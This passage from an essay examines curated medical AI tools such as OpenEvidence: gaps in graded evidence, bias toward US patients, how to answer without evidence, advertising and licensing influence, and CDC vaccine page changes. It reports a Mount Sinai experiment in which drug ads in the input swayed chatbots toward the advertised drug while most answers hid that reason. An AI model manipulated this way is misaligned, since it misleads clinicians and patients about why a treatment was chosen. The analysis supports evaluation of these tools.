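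which is about 460 here. With 100 questions, and about the same share of answers changing, a researcher could reliably detect only a gain of around 11 points. Every condition can use the same questions, so the main expense is finding several hundred claims that later trials have settled.

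## Questions the graded sources do not settle

Even a perfect curated tool could not answer some questions, because nobody has the evidence to settle them. *Certainty of evidence in Cochrane systematic reviews over 15 years* (Starck and Boutron, 2025) covers 59,979 GRADE ratings from 6,346 Cochrane reviews dated 2010 to 2025. An older count, *Patient-important outcomes in systematic reviews* (2018), covers 1,414 outcomes in 290 Cochrane reviews.

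| Certainty of evidence | 2025 count | 2018 count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 7% | 12% |
| Moderate | 24% | 28% |
| Low | 37% | 28% |
| Very low | 33% | 17% |
| No trial measured the outcome | Not included | 12% |

The newer figures are preliminary, because GPT-4o-mini extracted the ratings and Starck and Boutron were still checking them. The two columns also don't show a trend, because the older count covers only each review's main comparison, which researchers have probably studied more than the others. In their own data, Starck and Boutron found no improvement over time and possibly a decline, though newer reviews may ask different questions.

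Ratings can give a forecaster only limited help, because in the Cochrane updates they did little to separate the lower three groups, which hold more than nine in ten of the outcomes.

Cardiology has many large trials, but its guidelines look similar. Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, counted 10,923 recommendations in 76 European and US guidelines from 2013 to 2024. Only 14.1% had level A evidence, the highest grade (16.2% in the 2024 guidelines), and 46% relied on expert opinion. Yet 48.9% were class 1, the strongest class of recommendation. Even if every level A recommendation were class 1, 71% of class 1 recommendations would rest on weaker evidence.

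These counts don't measure how often a user's question lacks good evidence. Doctors probably ask more about common treatments with plenty of trials, while Cochrane's reviewers often pick a topic because people disagree about it.

### Missing, outdated and conflicting evidence

Burn care shows how large the gaps can be. *Exploring evidence gaps in clinical trials in thermal burns care* found 17 reliable reviews with GRADE tables, covering 207 outcomes. Reviewers rated the evidence very low for 101 of them and gave no rating for 45, usually because they had found no evidence. Only six outcomes had a high rating, all from one review of beta-blockers in critically ill patients, a wider group than people with burns.

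Evidence also goes out of date. Gomes and colleagues scored each cardiology guideline from 1 to 7 on its procedure for updates. Every European guideline scored 1, and the US ones averaged 2.7. For example, a tool that exactly quoted NICE's 2017 advice on lenses after cataract surgery could still have given people advice that no longer fitted the evidence.

When a journal retracts a trial, the reviews and guidelines that relied on it stay the same until someone revises them. A tool that screens out retracted papers will miss the retraction if it retrieves only the guideline.

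Reviewers may soon have more bad papers to catch. GRADE Working Group's *Do You Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) describes a study of papers based on 36 large health datasets. The researchers compared the number of papers published with the number forecast from the trend before 2023. They suspect that paper mills, which mass-produce manuscripts, are using AI to write formulaic analyses. A filter for randomised trials would remove most of these papers because they analyse existing data, but a system that favours recent papers could rank them higher.

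Evidence labels in guidelines from different countries can conflict because the panels define them differently. According to *Heart Failure Management in 2023*, Canada's heart failure guidelines use GRADE, while the European and US ones use two versions of the A-to-C levels. In the European scheme, evidence from a single randomised trial is level B. In GRADE, one good trial can be enough for a high rating, as it was for Shanchol after five years. A tool that prints both labels could therefore report a disagreement when the panels agree about the evidence.

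Guideline bodies don't always differ much. *Comparison of cardiac computed tomography recommendations in recent ESC vs. ACC/AHA guidelines* found no significant overall difference in the strength of European and US recommendations on heart CT scans. Level A evidence supported only 5% and 3.7% of them, respectively.

### Patients outside the United States

Even strong evidence can come from patients unlike those being treated. In *Promise or Precaution*, Benjamin, Masters and colleagues (2026) had 11 clinicians in six countries each test OpenEvidence on up to ten standard cases in June and July 2025. Every prompt began by naming the clinician's hospital and country. The clinicians rated 88% of the answers as completely or almost entirely accurate. But no reference came from the Global South, and the answer about a feverish child in Kenya didn't mention malaria. An answer about a suspected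 heart attack in Canada left out the Canadian Cardiovascular Society's guidelines.

The study can't support firm comparisons between countries. Of its eight clinicians outside the US, four were in Taiwan and one was in Kenya, and the people who wrote the prompts also rated the answers. The omission of malaria is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on a rating scale, though OpenEvidence may have fixed it since.

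An omission like this also affects calibration. Suppose a tool gives an 80% chance that a child's fever comes from a virus, and this is about right in Boston. Where malaria is common, the probability should be lower for the same symptoms. A developer who checked calibration only on US patients wouldn't notice the error.

Julia Martyniuk and Cara McNeil of the University of Toronto reviewed the product in *OpenEvidence* (August 2026). They report that its answers often assume a US practitioner unless the question specifies otherwise. They also asked its DeepConsult feature for cervical screening guidelines for patients aged 18 to 30 on 15 April 2026 and again on 13 May.

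| Answer | References | From US sources | Publication dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenEvidence, April | 13 | 92% | 2018–2026 |
| OpenEvidence, May | 23 | 83% | 2017–2026 |
| UpToDate | 74 | 68% | 1984–2026 |

New research is unlikely to explain all ten extra references, since the second list also included older sources than the first. This was only one question, and the counts don't show whether the advice changed. The extra references may have had little influence if the advice stayed the same. If it changed, a doctor who had followed the April answer might struggle to show later what it was based on. A dated record of the documents behind each answer would help in both cases.

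### What a tool can do when the evidence runs out

The evidence on rare diseases often has several of these gaps. *Assessing the Evidence Behind Guidelines in Cardiothoracic Surgery* includes a 2024 guideline on Ebstein anomaly, a rare heart defect in which a valve on the right side sits too low and usually leaks. None of the guideline's 12 recommendations has level A evidence.

Suppose an adult with Ebstein anomaly asks whether a certain heart failure drug will help keep them out of hospital, and the tool's collection has several good trials in ordinary heart failure but none in Ebstein anomaly. The tool has four options.

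| Option | Possible answer |
| --- | --- |
| Refuse | "I can't answer this from my sources." |
| Use general knowledge, with a label | "I'd put the chance that it helps at 40%. This comes from my training, and I have no source for it." |
| Reason from mechanism | "The drug removes excess fluid, which should ease the strain on your heart, so it may help. I found no trial that tested this." |
| Report the gap | "I found no trials in people with Ebstein anomaly. In ordinary heart failure the drug reduces hospital stays, but those patients' hearts fail for different reasons." |

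A refusal contains no probability to calibrate, but honesty requires the stated reason to be true. A model that refuses because its sources don't cover a question should say so, rather than say that there is no evidence, which is a much larger claim.

OpenEvidence declines non-medical requests, such as one for a poem. Contrary Research, which writes company profiles for investors, also reported in 2025 that the platform gives no answer when research is inconclusive. If "inconclusive" means low or very low certainty, it would give no answer on about 70% of the outcomes Starck and Boutron counted. That description doesn't seem to fit the current product, since OpenEvidence rarely refused hospital queries in the *Nature Medicine* study and now gives weak evidence a D. UpToDate refused about a fifth of the queries, which is closer to such a policy.

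A tool may answer from general knowledge when its sources don't cover a question. The developer has to check calibration separately on these questions. Suppose a tool's collection doesn't cover rare diseases, which account for one question in ten, and the tool is right on 50% of those questions and 90% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 86%. If it states 86% confidence every time, its expected calibration error is zero, but its confidence is 36 points too high on rare diseases. For the answer to be honest, the tool must label it as general knowledge next to the estimate and must not add a citation afterwards.

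**Reasoning from mechanism.** A plausible explanation can make a model too confident because every step has to hold. Suppose the drug has a 95% chance of removing enough fluid, doing so has a 70% chance of easing the strain on this kind of heart, and easing the strain has a 50% chance of preventing hospital stays. The whole chain then has a 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 33%, chance of holding. The drug might also help in some other way. If that has a 15% chance when the chain fails, the total rises to about 43%, still well below what the explanation suggests. Compression stockings after a stroke also had a sensible mechanism, but they did not reduce leg clots in a large trial. Honesty requires the tool to present the explanation as its own reasoning and not as a finding from the heart failure trials.

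**Reporting the gap.** A tool that finds nothing can't be sure that nothing exists. If a share *e* of such questions has a relevant study somewhere in the collection, and the search finds it with probability *s*, then after an empty search

$$\Pr(\text{study exists} \mid \text{none found}) = \frac{e(1-s)}{e(1-s) + (1-e)}$$

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a relevant study exists (*e*) and an 80% chance that the search would find it if it does (*s*). If the search finds nothing, there is still about an 8% chance that it missed a study. If *s* is only 50%, that chance rises to about 18%. Studies outside the collection would raise both figures. A model can therefore honestly say "I found no trials" after such a search, but it would need a much better search to say "no trials exist".

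For the patient with Ebstein anomaly, the best answer probably begins by stating the gap in the evidence, then gives the nearest evidence with its rating lowered for indirectness. The tool can add its own estimate if the developer has tested such estimates on questions without sources. A bare refusal is safer when a wrong guess could do serious harm, but the patient still has to decide something and may turn to a less careful chatbot. Benjamin and colleagues similarly recommend that when a tool can't adapt its advice to a country, it should admit this instead of giving general advice as if it applied.

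### Who controls and pays for the sources

Publishers' licences partly determine which texts a curated tool can use. Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* lists major journals, Cochrane reviews and the US cancer guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network among OpenEvidence's sources. If a publisher doesn't grant a licence, a tool may have only the abstracts of that publisher's papers, and abstracts tend to state results more strongly than the full text does.

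Licences can also create conflicts of interest. The study of clinicians' questions to OpenEvidence appeared in *JAMA*, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the company, as the French-language summary *OpenEvidence* points out. The deal gives outsiders a good reason to want independent figures, though it doesn't make the study's figures wrong.

Drug companies affect the collection earlier, because they fund many trials and choose which comparisons to test. A company has little reason to pay for a trial that might show an old, cheap drug to be as good as its own. GRADE can't correct for this, because reviewers can't rate a comparison that nobody has run.

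Advertising is a more visible source of influence. OpenEvidence is free for verified health professionals in the United States and Canada because it sells advertisements. According to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*, NBC News found that about 65% of US doctors used OpenEvidence in April 2026. Ziegelstein (2026), in *Are Physicians Easy Prey?*, argues that drug companies value such tools for reaching doctors at the moment of a decision. EBSCO, which sells a competing product, published Ziegelstein's article.

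OpenEvidence replies that advertisers "cannot and will never" influence its answers, and that its answers and advertisements are handled by unconnected systems. Its policy, last updated in August 2024, also lets the company change the rules at any time.

If that separation failed, users would struggle to notice. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave 12 general models 33 clinical cases, each either alone or just after a clearly labelled drug advertisement. The models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. They mostly switched between acceptable treatments, so the answers still looked sound. In a subset where the models wrote free-text answers, only 29.9% mentioned the advertisement.

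The effect varied a lot between companies. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), a French-language summary, reports a rise of more than 20 points for each of Google's three models and no clear effect for Anthropic's three most advanced. The models' stated confidence didn't change.

The researchers put the advertisement directly into the model's input, which OpenEvidence says it doesn't do, so the experiment provides no evidence that the company's answers are biased. It does show that evidence grades are a poor safeguard, because when two drugs have equally strong evidence, a model can always pick the advertised one and still give it a correct grade and a real citation. The dishonesty would be in hiding the reason for the choice. An auditor could look for this by asking the same questions before and after a drug's advertising campaign begins.

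### When official advice changes without new evidence

Governments can also change sources that a tool treats as authoritative. Until 19 November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stated on a page of its website that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism, according to CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. In the new version, the CDC wrote that "Vaccines do not cause autism" was "not an evidence-based claim", according to the Associated Press's *CDC website changed to contradict scientific conclusion that vaccines don’t cause autism* (2025).

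The health department told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that authorities had ignored studies supporting a link and that the new page reflected "gold standard" science. Sean O'Leary of the American Academy of Pediatrics responded that he no longer knew whether people could trust the CDC.

A federal court temporarily blocked the government's changes to the childhood vaccine schedule in March 2026, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026). Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in August that recommends fewer vaccines for most children. In *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), KFF expects the order to have little immediate effect, partly because states increasingly set their own policies. Brown (2026),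 in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, found that many paediatricians no longer send families to the CDC for information and that some now write their own.

This matters for curated tools because some rely on the CDC. According to Martyniuk and McNeil, OpenEvidence's chief executive said the company originally trained on freely available US government material, including the CDC's. A tool that accepts sources by organisation name will pick up an organisation's new wording at the next update and cite it accurately.

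The CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism in November 2025. A well-calibrated model should change its estimate of whether vaccines cause autism only as far as the new page is evidence on that question. If officials would have rewritten the page whether or not vaccines cause autism, the rewrite is no evidence either way, and the model should stay as confident as before that they don't. An honest answer would give the scientific conclusion, report the CDC's change and its date, and explain that paediatricians dispute the change. To answer this way, a tool needs to keep old versions of its sources and record which studies each claim relies on.

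### Fields with few trials or other standards

Even in health research, many reviewers don't grade their evidence. Siedler, Tangri and colleagues (2025) found that only about a third of systematic reviews in the leading medical journals over 11 years had assessed certainty. In public health the share was 6.6%, according to *Characteristics of the sources, evaluation, and grading of the certainty of evidence*. The public health reviews that used GRADE gave a high rating to 9.9% of their 111 outcomes. In a field like this, a curated tool mostly has to rate the evidence itself, which models don't yet do reliably.

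Applying GRADE's rules to a field without randomised trials can also produce misleading ratings. Climate scientists can't run such trials on the planet, so the rules would start most climate evidence at low certainty. But physics and many independent measurements leave no serious doubt that greenhouse gases warm the Earth. The IPCC's confidence scale suits this evidence better because it considers whether different lines of evidence agree.

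An answer key made from IPCC labels, like one made from Cochrane's conclusions, can't test whether its source was right. Nobody will know for decades whether the panel's projections to 2100 are accurate. Developers could check calibration on shorter forecasts instead, such as next year's average temperature, but good results wouldn't guarantee good estimates for the end of the century.

In conservation, researchers can run experiments, but the results may not apply elsewhere. A careful trial might show that nest boxes help one species of owl in Finland, while a park manager in Spain wants to know about a different species. The main doubt is indirectness, as it was for the patient with Ebstein anomaly. A tool for conservation would therefore need to show the species, habitat and country beside each rating, because evidence rated "high certainty" for the Finnish owl could be much less certain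 for the Spanish one.
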